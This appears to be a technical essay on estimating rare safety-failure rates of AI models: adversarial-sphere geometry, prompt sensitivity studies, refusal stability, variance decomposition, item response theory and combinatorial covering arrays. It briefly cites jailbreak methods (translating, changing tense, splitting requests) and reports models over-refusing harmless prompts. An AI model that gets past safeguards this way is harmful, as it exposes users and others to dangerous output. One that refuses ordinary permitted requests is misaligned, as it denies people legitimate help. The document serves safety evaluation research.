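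These results are about average performance, which can be excellent in high dimensions even when most new inputs are far from the old ones. But the failures that matter in a safety test can be too rare to affect an average much.

### Rare errors that are close to almost everything

Failures can be very rare and still lie close to nearly every input. In the toy system, an input has on average 0.4 of the four fatal features, so it is 3.6 feature changes away from the nearest failing input. Two random inputs differ in 5.4 features on average, so a typical input is closer to a failure than to another typical input. If the system had 3,000 features, two random inputs would differ in about 540, and even the nearest of 520 tested items would typically differ from a new input in nearly 500, while the nearest failure would still be 3.6 changes away on average.

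Gilmer, Metz and colleagues demonstrated this in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018). They trained a neural network to tell which of two spheres a random point came from. The spheres were in 500-dimensional space and had the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. By the rule of three, its error rate was below about 1 in 7 million.

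Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors by starting at random points on the inner sphere and moving each one along the sphere in small steps that made the network's answer worse. They found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on this sphere were 1.25 apart.

The network therefore gave correct answers for millions of points that were far from any training example, and wrong answers for points very close to ones it got right. A method that relied on closeness would have done much worse. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes that a point on the outer sphere is generally closer to points on the inner sphere than to others on its own (the typical distances are 1.64 and 1.84 for these radii), so copying the nearest neighbour's answer fails on the whole outer sphere.

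Gilmer and colleagues also proved that errors on a high-dimensional sphere have to be close to most points, whatever the model. The argument has three steps:

1. If a point is drawn at random from a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, each of its coordinates is close to normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. When d is large, nearly all points are therefore close to the equator, whichever direction counts as north.
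2. An older theorem shows that a set of errors with a given share μ of the surface is, on average, farthest from random points when it forms a cap around a pole. Any other arrangement puts the errors closer.
3. A cap that contains a share μ of the surface has to reach down to a height of z/√d above the equator, where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. Since most points are near the equator, the average distance to the cap is about z/√d.

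For an error rate of 0.1%, z is 3.09. In 10,000 dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about 3.09/100, or 0.03, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. Reducing the error rate raises this upper limit only slowly. To double it, the developer would have to cut the rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3 billion, and would need to test more than nine billion items without finding an error to confirm it.

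The theorem gives an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error, so a real model's errors could be much closer. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs in 500 dimensions, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distance was close to the limit. One design was a simple network whose errors they could work out from its coefficients. Trained on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random samples, but 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the range that a perfect solution requires, and they estimated its error rate at about 10^−20. With 50 million training points, the same design made no errors anywhere, so high dimension does not make errors inevitable, and the theorem applies only to models that make some.

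### What carries over to images and text

The proof relies on the symmetry of the sphere, where the data vary equally in every direction, unlike real images. Gilmer and colleagues tried to construct a similar limit for handwritten digits and found none that could explain the errors of real networks. They defined a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the images and was on average 6.59 away from them. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3. The geometry allows errors about five times as far away, so something else, such as the way the network learned, must have put them closer. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also says that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

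Text differs even more from the sphere. A prompt can't move by 0.03, because the smallest possible change is to one token (or one character), and that may already change the meaning. The theorem still has a rough counterpart for strings. If a prompt consisted of d tokens drawn independently, and a share μ of such prompts failed, McDiarmid's inequality from probability theory implies that reaching a failure would require changing at most √(d × ln(1/μ)/2) tokens on average. For a failure rate of 0.1%, this bound is 19 tokens in a prompt of 100 and 186 in a prompt of 10,000, which is less than 2% of the longer prompt.

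Tokens in real text are far from independent, and replacing 19 words in a paragraph with arbitrary ones would usually produce nonsense. The inequality therefore proves little about ordinary prompts. It is more relevant to attacks, since attackers can use nonsense, and to very long inputs, where even a small proportion of the text contains many words that could be changed.

The general lesson does apply to text, because it doesn't depend on the geometry of the sphere. We can't infer from a low failure rate how far a typical prompt is from the nearest failure. Finding that distance for a language model requires measuring how its behaviour changes between similar prompts.

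### Fewer dimensions than there seem to be

All these calculations depend on the number of dimensions. Counting one dimension per token in a prompt may give far too many, because nearly all combinations of tokens are gibberish. The intrinsic dimension is the smaller number of quantities needed to describe the variation among inputs that actually occur, or among the model's responses to them.

If the intrinsic dimension is low, much of the problem goes away. Bengio and colleagues note that when data lie on a smooth curved surface inside a larger space, only the dimension of the surface matters to a method that compares near neighbours. Beyer and colleagues placed a million points on a flat plane within a space of up to 100 dimensions, and the contrast between near and far points stayed about the same as in two dimensions. This contrast also remains when the data form tight clusters and every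 query falls inside one of them. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) adds a converse to Beyer and colleagues' theorem: nearest neighbours remain meaningful if the spread of distances does not vanish relative to the average and there are enough data.

Researchers disagree about how often real data are like this. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024), a monograph on searching large collections of embeddings (lists of numbers a model uses to represent texts or images), states that such data lie on or near a low-dimensional surface. But when Beyer and colleagues tried to estimate the intrinsic dimension of two real data sets, their method gave no usable answer, and they concluded that the data were probably high-dimensional.

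Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied to Balestriero and colleagues in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* by measuring the intrinsic dimension inside trained networks. The networks classified handwritten digits or small photographs, and he measured the last layer before the output, which has 128 artificial neurons. He used a second network, an autoencoder, to compress the 128 activity levels to a few numbers and then reconstruct them. He fed the reconstruction back into the original network and checked whether it still classified images as well as before. Four to eight numbers were enough, and the more accurate networks needed fewer.

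In these compressed spaces, most of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The two papers are consistent because the same input can be inside the hull in one space (interpolation) and outside it in another (extrapolation). Bonnasse-Gahot illustrates this with two neurons that respond to positions along a line. A point halfway between two training points on the line is inside their hull, but the pair of activity levels it produces is not on the straight segment between the pairs produced by the training points, so it is outside the hull of those pairs.

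When he compressed the activity to 16 numbers, about half of the test images fell outside the hull, so he could compare them with the images inside it. An image's distance to the nearest training image was a better predictor of whether the network would classify it correctly than whether the image was inside the hull. This is evidence for local generalisation, with distance measured in a space that the network has learned.

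If four dimensions were enough to describe a language model's behaviour, the cube calculation would require 5^4 = 625 tests, not many more than the 520 prompts in AdvBench. With eight dimensions it would require 390,625, which is feasible for software. However, Bonnasse-Gahot's networks sorted images into ten categories, which is much simpler than answering any question in any language. He also judges the compression by overall accuracy, to within about one percentage point. If a failure that affects 1 input in 10,000 depended on information the compression had discarded, accuracy would hardly change and the failure would go unnoticed.

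Only four of the toy system's 30 features affect the result, so a tester who knew which four could establish the system's behaviour completely with 16 tests, one for each combination. But a tester can't identify those four from 520 random items without a failure.

### Which distance between prompts?

The reasoning so far depends on being able to measure how far apart two inputs are, but researchers have no agreed measure for prompts. The simplest is the number of edits, which counts the words or characters inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one prompt into the other. It is easy to compute but often misleading. For example, deleting "process" from "How do I kill a python process?" turns a question about computers into one about a snake.

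Embeddings do better, because the models that produce them learn to give similar numbers to texts with similar content. Routers, programs that send each query to whichever of several language models is likely to answer it best, provide some evidence that language models' performance varies fairly smoothly with distance in an embedding space. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) tested a simple router that looks up the most similar past queries and checks which models did well on them. It matched or beat more complex, trained routers, and it lost less performance on queries of a different kind from those it had seen (2.63 points against 6.67). *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared the same method with 11 other routers on five benchmarks. The trained routers were hardly better at ranking the models for a given query, gaining at most 0.006 on the measure used.

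These results concern whether a model answers correctly, and wrong answers are common enough to show a pattern. A router that misjudged 1 query in 10,000 would still be considered excellent. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* also warns that neighbours may be a poor guide for unusual queries with few similar ones on record, and attackers have good reason to write such queries. Embeddings can also place a harmful request close to a harmless one on the same subject, and a safety test needs to distinguish the two.

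The same paper recommends checking whether queries that are close in the embedding space tend to get similar results before relying on this method. A safety tester could do the same with prompts, but only if some prompts failed. If all 520 prompts passed, every pair has the same result regardless of distance, so the check can't show whether distance matters.

A measure based on meaning would better match what people mean when they call two prompts similar. Two prompts would be close if they asked for the same thing, whatever the wording. A person or another language model would have to judge this, and the model under test might still treat the two prompts differently. The attacks that Kaur cites exploit such differences by keeping the request and changing the tense or the language.

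A tester could instead define two prompts as close when the model responds to them similarly. The Lipschitz condition would then hold automatically, but the tester would have to run an untested prompt to find out how close it was to the tested ones.

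## How much does a language model's behaviour change between similar prompts?

Researchers test how a model treats similar prompts by running several versions of a prompt and comparing the results. Some versions change the wording or layout but keep the meaning, while others change the details of a task but keep its structure. Most of these experiments count correct answers, but a few look at refusals.

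### Early experiments

In 2020, Gardner and colleagues had experts make small changes to the test items in ten language datasets, usually so that the correct answer changed. For example, replacing a couple of words can turn a favourable film review into an unfavourable one. They called the altered versions of an item a contrast set. Models did worse on the contrast sets than on the original items, by up to 25%. A model can do well on an ordinary test by relying on words that usually accompany the right answer. A contrast set exposes this by changing the answer while leaving most of those words in place. Later experiments mostly check whether a model keeps its answer when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same.

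In 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as the separators between their parts. The largest swing in accuracy they found, which was not typical, was 76 percentage points (cited in Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Same Question, Different Answers*).

For their study GSM-Symbolic (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a standard benchmark, into templates. They filled in new names and numbers to make 50 variants of each problem, which had different answers but required the same steps. They tested 25 models and found that accuracy consistently fell on the variants. They concluded that the models' logical reasoning was limited.

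Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of these models, using a statistical method that accounts for similarities between a model's results on variants of the same problem. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the original problems, and once they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. The other models may also have been affected, because with only 100 original problems, a real fall of a few points is hard to distinguish from luck.

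Długosz and colleagues left out proprietary models and anything newer than the original list. Faghih and colleagues, who reworded GSM8K problems without changing the numbers, give some idea of how later models behave. Each of their 13 models had an average score across the different wordings that was 3.3 to 6.4 points below its score on the original problems. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, fell from 94.0% to 89.7%. Faulty rewordings could explain part of the fall, since people who checked a sample of the reworded questions from the study's four benchmarks agreed that 92% to 98% meant exactly the same as the originals. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions.

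Another possible reason is that random changes to a prompt can push a model's outputs in a consistent direction. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, made 200 small changes to each of their prompts, such as typing errors or a new layout, and ran them on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For many of the quantities the models compute, the average over the changed prompts differed from the value for the original prompt. The original prompt can therefore be an unrepresentative member of its own neighbourhood. (The study can't show how common the problem is, because Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks on which the changes lowered accuracy by more than 1%.)

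### How much of the variation comes from the scoring?

A result can also change because the scoring program fails to recognise a correct answer. Some programs search the response for an answer in a fixed form. Others compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options, without using a written response. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that these methods cause much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier studies reported.

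"Flaw or Artifact? Rethinking Prompt Sensitivity in Evaluating LLMs" tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. The templates changed the instructions and the answer format (for example, from letters to numbers) but not the question. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the responses matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. On the MATH benchmark, where the scoring program could recognise different ways of writing the same expression, accuracy was about as stable with the program as with the judge.

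This is good evidence that some of the largest swings came from the scoring. Whether these swings count as failures depends on how people use the model. Someone who reads the answer won't mind whether it begins with "B" or "(2)", but a program that expects a letter may stop working.

Replacing the scoring program with a language model doesn't always solve the problem. Guard models are language models that check other models' outputs for safety. Pinneri and Louizos found in *When Meaning Doesn't Matter* that they often give significantly different scores to responses that mean the same thing. In a safety test, rewording a response might therefore change its score even if its meaning stays the same.

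### Stable averages and changing answers

Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompt templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, which they present as evidence that templates make little difference. The other 27% were answered correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others. This share was 12% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. A model's average score can stay almost the same when the template changes, because the questions it newly gets wrong roughly cancel out those it newly gets right.

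Faghih and colleagues designed their study to measure this. They used GPT-4.1 mini to reword questions from four benchmarks and discarded rewordings that were too close to the original or failed automatic checks of meaning. They set the models to choose the most probable token each time, to keep chance out of the answers. On the two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, each answer could count as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4.1 gave these results:

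| Benchmark | Accuracy on original wording | Average accuracy over all wordings | Questions whose result changed with the wording | Questions whose original result matched the most common one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 30% | 86% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21% | 91% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15% | 97% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 8% | 95% |

Rewording the questions in SimpleQA changed average accuracy by less than one point, but it changed the result for almost a third of the questions. A smaller model, Qwen 3 1.7B, scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA with the original wordings, and also 16.9% when each question was scored by its most common result across wordings. The two results still differed for 23% of the questions.

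The share of questions with a changed result depends on how many wordings the tester tries, since each one is another chance to find a different answer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) added up to five rewordings of each question and found that the share with a single consistent answer fell with each addition. So we can't treat the 30% for GPT-4.1 as a fixed property of the model or compare it directly with the 27% from Hua and colleagues' 12 templates.

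In Faghih and colleagues' experiments, larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were generally more consistent, but their behaviour still varied. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reports a similar difference between models on rephrased yes/no questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Qwen 3 gave the same answer nearly every time, while the weaker Llama 3.1's answers were closer to an even split. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may overstate how much the leading models of 2026 vary.

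### Do refusals change with the wording?

A model can refuse a harmless request because it looks dangerous, but accept the same request when it is worded differently. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, started from 2,000 such prompts and wrote five variants of each, leaving about 10,000 after filtering. GPT-4o mini refused 3.8% of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo 6.3% and the older Llama 2 13B 62%. For each refused prompt, the researchers looked up the most similar prompts that the model had accepted. Models that refused more often were not always less consistent.

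These results are less reliable than those for factual questions. Anonto and colleagues detected refusals by looking for words such as "sorry" and "can't", so a helpful response that began with an apology could count as a refusal. They also made some variants by softening or strengthening the key words, and checked only fairly loosely that the meaning stayed the same, so some variants may really have been more alarming than others.

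Most of the evidence on harmful requests comes from attacks. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) say that a key weakness of language models is that safe behaviour does not carry over between inputs with the same meaning. They found new ways to get past models' safeguards by translating a request or splitting it across several messages or images. But they searched for changes that would work, so their results don't show how often an ordinary rewording would get past the safeguards.

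The wording of a test prompt may itself produce unusual behaviour. *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots* reports that Qwen 3 and Llama 3 broke the rules significantly more often on the published wording of a widely circulated safety prompt, and on equivalents of roughly the same length. The suggested explanation is that the prompt had entered the models' training data. If so, results from a well-known test prompt can be misleading about how a model treats the same request in new words.

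### Separating the wording from chance

If a model refuses one wording and answers another, the difference may be due to the wording or to chance. To tell these apart, the tester has to run each wording several times.

Results can change even when the prompt stays the same. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and sampled five responses to each request at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. At a temperature of 1, the label varied across the five responses for 13% to 24% of the prompts, depending on the model. At a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, it still varied for 5% to 12%. Larsen attributes this to small differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to inconsistency in the judge. Similar causes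 could explain some of the changes that Faghih and colleagues found between wordings, even though they also turned off random sampling.

The instability was concentrated in certain kinds of request. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models, Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. 89% of the requests for copyrighted text were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. He suggests that models are least consistent where it is unclear what counts as harm.

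A small invented example shows how to measure the two sources of variation. Suppose a tester has four wordings of one request, with elicitation probabilities of 0%, 0%, 20% and 60%. If the tester picks a wording at random and takes one response, the chance of a failure is 20%. The variance of a yes/no result with probability p is p(1 − p), so here it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. It has two parts:

- The within-prompt variance is the average of p(1 − p) over the four wordings, which is (0 + 0 + 0.16 + 0.24)/4 = 0.10.
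- The between-prompt variance is the average squared difference between each wording's probability and the overall 20%, which is (0.04 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.16)/4 = 0.06.

The wording therefore accounts for 0.06/0.16, or 37.5%, of the variance, and chance accounts for the rest.

A real tester doesn't know the four probabilities. With one response to each wording, the tester might see a single failure, but this would also happen 41% of the time if all four wordings had a 20% chance of failure. With ten responses to each, the tester might see 0, 0, 2 and 6 failures. A wording with a 20% chance of failure would produce six or more failures in ten only 0.6% of the time, so the tester would have good reason to think that the wording matters.

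A tester can also use this split to decide how to divide a limited number of responses among wordings. If the tester takes r responses to each of m wordings, and the wordings are a random sample of the ways people might phrase the request, the variance of the average is 0.06/m + 0.10/(m × r). With 40 responses in total, this is 0.0175 for four wordings with ten responses each, but 0.004 for 40 wordings with one response each. New wordings therefore improve the estimate of the average more than repeats do, although repeating a prompt shows how much chance contributes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) extends the same calculation to whole tests by adding a third source of variance, the choice of items.

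How much of the variation in responses comes from the prompt, and how much from chance, depends on what the tester measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compared several models on creative tasks. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the responses were, and chance explained 11%. For the quantity of output, the prompt explained 4% and chance 34%. Most of the remaining variance came from differences between models.

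*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested the safety of four models by giving each model 90 prompts, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0. It compared the results with a conventional test that took three responses per prompt. The open models GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B looked almost equally safe in the conventional test, scoring 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. With 100 responses per prompt, 7.8% of GPT-OSS's responses and 19.5% of Gemma's counted as failures. Broadwater concludes that conventional tests can hide large differences in reliability.

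Repetition alone can't explain this gap, because three responses per prompt estimate the same average failure rate as 100, only less precisely. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. The conventional test gave half a point to responses that did not clearly refuse, while the repeated test counted them as failures. But giving half points in the repeated test would raise Gemma's score only to about 0.88, still far below 0.978, so the two tests probably differed in some other way. The failure rates also depend heavily on what counts as a failure. If only harmful responses count, the rates are 1.3% for GPT-OSS and 5.4% for Gemma.

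Repeating a prompt still helps find occasional failures, because a prompt that elicits a failure 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three runs in a row.

### How well does one result predict the next?

In the last column of the GPT-4.1 table, the result on the original wording matched the most common result for 86% to 97% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. But a tester could predict some of these most common results without looking at the original result. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1's most common result was correct for 93.6% of the questions, so always predicting "correct" would do nearly as well as using the original result, which was right 97% of the time. On SimpleQA, where GPT-4.1 got about half the questions wrong, looking at the original result helped much more.

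Let ρ be the correlation between a model's results on different versions of the same question. Hua and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is practically the same as ρ when answers are marked right or wrong. It was between 0.67 and 0.79 on each of the six benchmarks, so extra prompt templates add little to the effective sample size. Suppose a share a of all answers is correct. If the model answers one version of a question correctly, the probability that it also answers another version correctly is a + ρ(1 − a). If it gets the first version wrong, that probability is a(1 − ρ).

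On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 had an accuracy of about 90% and a ρ of 0.77. Its chance of answering a question correctly with one template was therefore about 98% if it had answered correctly with another, and about 21% if it had not. Success with one template predicts success with another fairly well here, but these templates changed only the instructions, and rewording the question itself could make a bigger difference.

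The same formulas apply to safety failures, although nobody has established ρ for rare ones. Suppose a model fails on 1 prompt in 10,000 and ρ is again 0.77. If the model passes on one wording of a request, the chance that it fails on another falls to about 1 in 43,000. If it fails on the first wording, that chance rises to 77%. Even if ρ were only 0.1, one failure would raise the chance from 0.01% to 10%, while a pass would lower it only to 0.009%. A tester who finds a failure should therefore try other wordings of the same request, because they are far more likely to fail than a fresh prompt. These probabilities apply to typical rewordings, and an attacker who searches for a wording that works can succeed much more often.

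## Can behaviour on new inputs be predicted from a few of their features?

A tester who knew which four features matter could predict the toy system's behaviour on any input. For a language model, the equivalent would be a short description of each prompt that contains everything the model's behaviour depends on. The length of this description would be the intrinsic dimension of that behaviour. The tester would then have to cover only the possible descriptions, which might be few, instead of all possible prompts.

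Nobody has such a description for a language model, but researchers have tried to approximate one. Some infer the features from test results, others have a language model rate each question against a rubric, and software engineers list in advance the features they think might matter.

### One number for each question

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, describes each question by its difficulty β and each test-taker by an ability θ. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − β))). The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty. An AI model with ability 1.5 has a 62% chance of answering a question of difficulty 1 correctly, and an 18% chance at difficulty 3.

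The tester estimates these numbers by finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. The tester can then use the formula to predict the result on a question that the test-taker hasn't answered. If other models have already answered the question, their results show its difficulty, and the new model's answers to other questions show its ability.

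Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, used the same idea to find out how much a model's score depends on the prompt template. They treated each template as a separate test-taker, so that θ measures how well one model does with that template. MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, and running all of them with 100 templates would take 1.4 million runs. Their method, PromptEval, needs far fewer:

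1. The tester picks a small set of template–question pairs, balanced so that every template gets about the same number of questions and every question about the same number of templates.
2. The tester runs these pairs and fits the abilities and difficulties to the results, which takes a few seconds on a laptop.
3. For each template, the tester combines the actual results on the questions it was run with and the predicted probabilities for all the others. This gives an estimated score.
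4. Sorting the 100 estimated scores shows the median template, the worst 5%, and so on.

Suppose the tester ran a question of difficulty 1 with template A but not with template B, whose ability is 0.5. The formula predicts a 38% chance of a correct answer with B, and that figure goes into B's estimated score.

With 200 runs per subject, less than 1% of the total, PromptEval estimated the median template's score accurately. Estimating the whole spread of template scores on MMLU took about as many runs as two ordinary single-template tests. Averaging each template's few results was much less accurate. The best versions of PromptEval also used features of the templates, such as an embedding or the number of line breaks, so that results with one template helped predict results with similar ones.

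Estimates for the worst templates, which a safety tester would care about most, needed more runs than estimates for the median. PromptEval also covers only a pool of templates chosen beforehand, and Maia Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose the pool. The templates that worked best varied with no consistent pattern across the 15 open models they tested, so one model's template results are a poor guide to another's.

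A more basic limitation of the Rasch formula is its assumption that moving from template A to template B multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor for every question. A jailbreak template that works only on requests about chemistry violates this assumption. Suppose the formula gives a 0.25% chance of failure for some template and request, but that pair always fails. A tester who runs 1% of the pairs will probably never run this one, and including it would hardly change the template's average. If the model passes every test, the formula is no help, because the best fit is an infinite ability and a predicted failure rate of zero.

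### Nineteen numbers for each question

A question that no model has answered yet has no estimated difficulty. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by describing what a question requires. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for rating one kind of demand from 0 (none) to 5 and above. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to complete it. A nineteenth number is the chance of guessing wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

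For example, in one psychological test, people must say where Sally will look for her marble after Anne has moved it without Sally seeing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Comparing such a demand profile with a model's abilities can explain a failure as well as predict it. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question requires 4.

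OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of questions and agreed on a level for each. The correlation between their levels and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 across the 18 demands, ranging from 0.75 to 0.94.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B's ability in natural science was 4.3, and its accuracy on the questions used to calculate this was 62%. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. This makes ability more useful than accuracy for predicting results on a new set of questions, which may be harder or easier than the old one.

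To predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of 15 models, using that model's results on other questions. The program takes a question's 19 numbers as input and outputs the probability of a correct answer. They judged the predictions on discrimination, which is how well the program separates the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong, and on calibration, which is whether the stated probabilities match the frequencies. If a program is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% chance of being correct are correct.

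Zhou and colleagues compared these programs with others that used embeddings of the questions, and with language models fine-tuned (trained further) to predict success. On new questions from familiar tasks, the programs using demand profiles distinguished successes from failures about as well as the best of these alternatives and were considerably better calibrated. On tasks and benchmarks absent from their training data, they predicted substantially better. Zhou and colleagues explain that embeddings can pick up patterns that hold only within one benchmark, whereas a demand for logical reasoning means the same thing across benchmarks.

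This is good evidence that a short description can support predictions beyond the tested distribution, at least about whether a model can do a task. *Scales++* (2025) has since used 16 of the scales to choose small benchmark subsets that are cheaper to run.

Good calibration means less when failures are rare. A program that gave every input in the toy system a 0.01% chance of failure would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find the failures. The profiles also leave out small differences that affect results. Two wordings of a question make similar demands, so they should get similar profiles and predictions, even though a model may answer only one correctly.

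The 18 scales also don't measure whether a request is harmful. Questions about making a medicine and making a poison could have identical profiles, although a model might answer one and refuse the other. Zhou and colleagues say others could add scales for tendencies that affect safety. Those scales would need to predict what a model tends to do, and the program would still need examples of failures to learn from.

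### Covering every combination of four features

Combinatorial testing can be done without any earlier failures. The tester lists the features that might matter, then builds a small set of tests in which, for any t features, every combination of their values occurs at least once. This set is called a covering array of strength t.

With four yes/no features, five tests are enough to cover every combination of any two features, while covering every combination of all four would take 16. One test has none of the features, and each of the other four is missing a different one. For any two features A and B, both are absent in the first test, only A is absent in another, only B is absent in another, and both are present in the remaining two.

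In the toy system, 30 features can form 27,405 groups of four, and each group has 16 possible combinations of present and absent. An array of strength four includes all 438,480 of these combinations. One of them has all four fatal features present, so at least one test must fail. The other 26 features can take any values in that test, because they don't affect whether the system fails.

The array can be small because every test contains one combination from each of the 27,405 groups. Lecture slides by Kuhn, a computer scientist at NIST, give a size of 85 tests for 34 on-off switches. Deleting four of the switches leaves all combinations of the others in place, so 85 tests are also enough for 30 features. Fewer may be enough, since *Simulated Annealing for Constructing Binary Covering Arrays of Variable Strength* (Torres-Jimenez and Rodriguez-Tello) lists an array of 50 tests for 25 features.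 *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives a minimum of 30 tests for 13 features, and adding features never lowers the minimum. The smallest array for the toy system therefore has between 30 and 85 tests.

By comparison, 520 inputs drawn from ordinary use have a 95% chance of missing the failure. Much of the difference arises because each feature is present in 10% of ordinary inputs but in roughly half of the tests in a typical array. If the tester chose the features for 85 tests by flipping coins, the chance of triggering the failure would be 99.6%. The array is certain to trigger such a failure for every group of four features. Neither the array nor the coin-flip tests measure how often the system fails in use.

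Coin flips also show why the size of an array grows so slowly with the number of features. A random test has a 1 in 16 chance of containing any given combination of four features, so N random tests all miss it with probability (15/16)^N. Multiplying this by the 438,480 combinations gives the expected number missing from all N tests. At N = 202 this falls below 1, so at least one set of 202 tests contains every combination. With 3,000 features there are about 54 trillion combinations, more than 100 million times as many, but N rises only to 490. Each additional test covers, on average, a sixteenth of the combinations still missing, so the number of tests needed grows with the logarithm of the number of combinations. Lawrence and colleagues confirm that for a fixed strength, the smallest array grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of features.

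Covering a cube with a grid of tests, by contrast, took five times as many tests for each added dimension. The array avoids this growth by relying on the assumption that only a few features matter at a time, and the tester doesn't need to know which ones.

Once a test has failed, the tester can find the cause by switching one feature at a time and running the test again. In the toy system, this takes 30 more tests. Switching any of the four fatal features stops the failure, and switching any other makes no difference.

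### How many factors does a failure need?

Covering larger groups of settings takes many more tests. For a system with ten settings and 184,320 possible combinations, Kuhn gives 32 tests to cover all pairs, 570 to cover all groups of four and 8,330 to cover all groups of six. Whether combinatorial testing is practical therefore depends on how many factors must combine to cause a failure.

Failures in ordinary software seem to depend on very few conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for managing scientific data and compared them with earlier studies. In one of these studies, which covered medical device recalls, 109 recalls had enough detail to analyse. Testing all pairs of settings would have revealed 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions.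 In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn (2012) describes a typical two-condition failure, which occurred when an altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres a minute.

Kuhn and colleagues expected software already in use to fail only in more complicated circumstances than software still in development, because developers should have fixed the simple faults. The data did not clearly show this. Later work has supported the general finding. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved no more than six variables.

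These figures come from failures that someone noticed and managed to explain, so they probably understate the share of failures that need many conditions. If each condition is met 10% of the time, independently of the others, a failure that needs four conditions occurs once in 10,000 uses and one that needs ten occurs once in 10 billion. Bug reports will contain many failures of the first kind and almost none of the second, even if the software has equal numbers of both kinds of fault.

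If no failure needs more than t features, an array of strength t that produces no failures supports the claim that no combination of the listed features causes one. For the toy system, 85 tests could replace a billion. But Kuhn and colleagues point out that nobody can know in advance how many features are needed to trigger every failure. They suggest looking at past failures in similar systems and adding a margin, for example by testing groups of five features if no known failure has needed more than four.

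These studies contain no comparable record for language models. A model's failures might depend on a few features, such as the language of the request and the role the user assigns it, or on the combined effect of hundreds of words.

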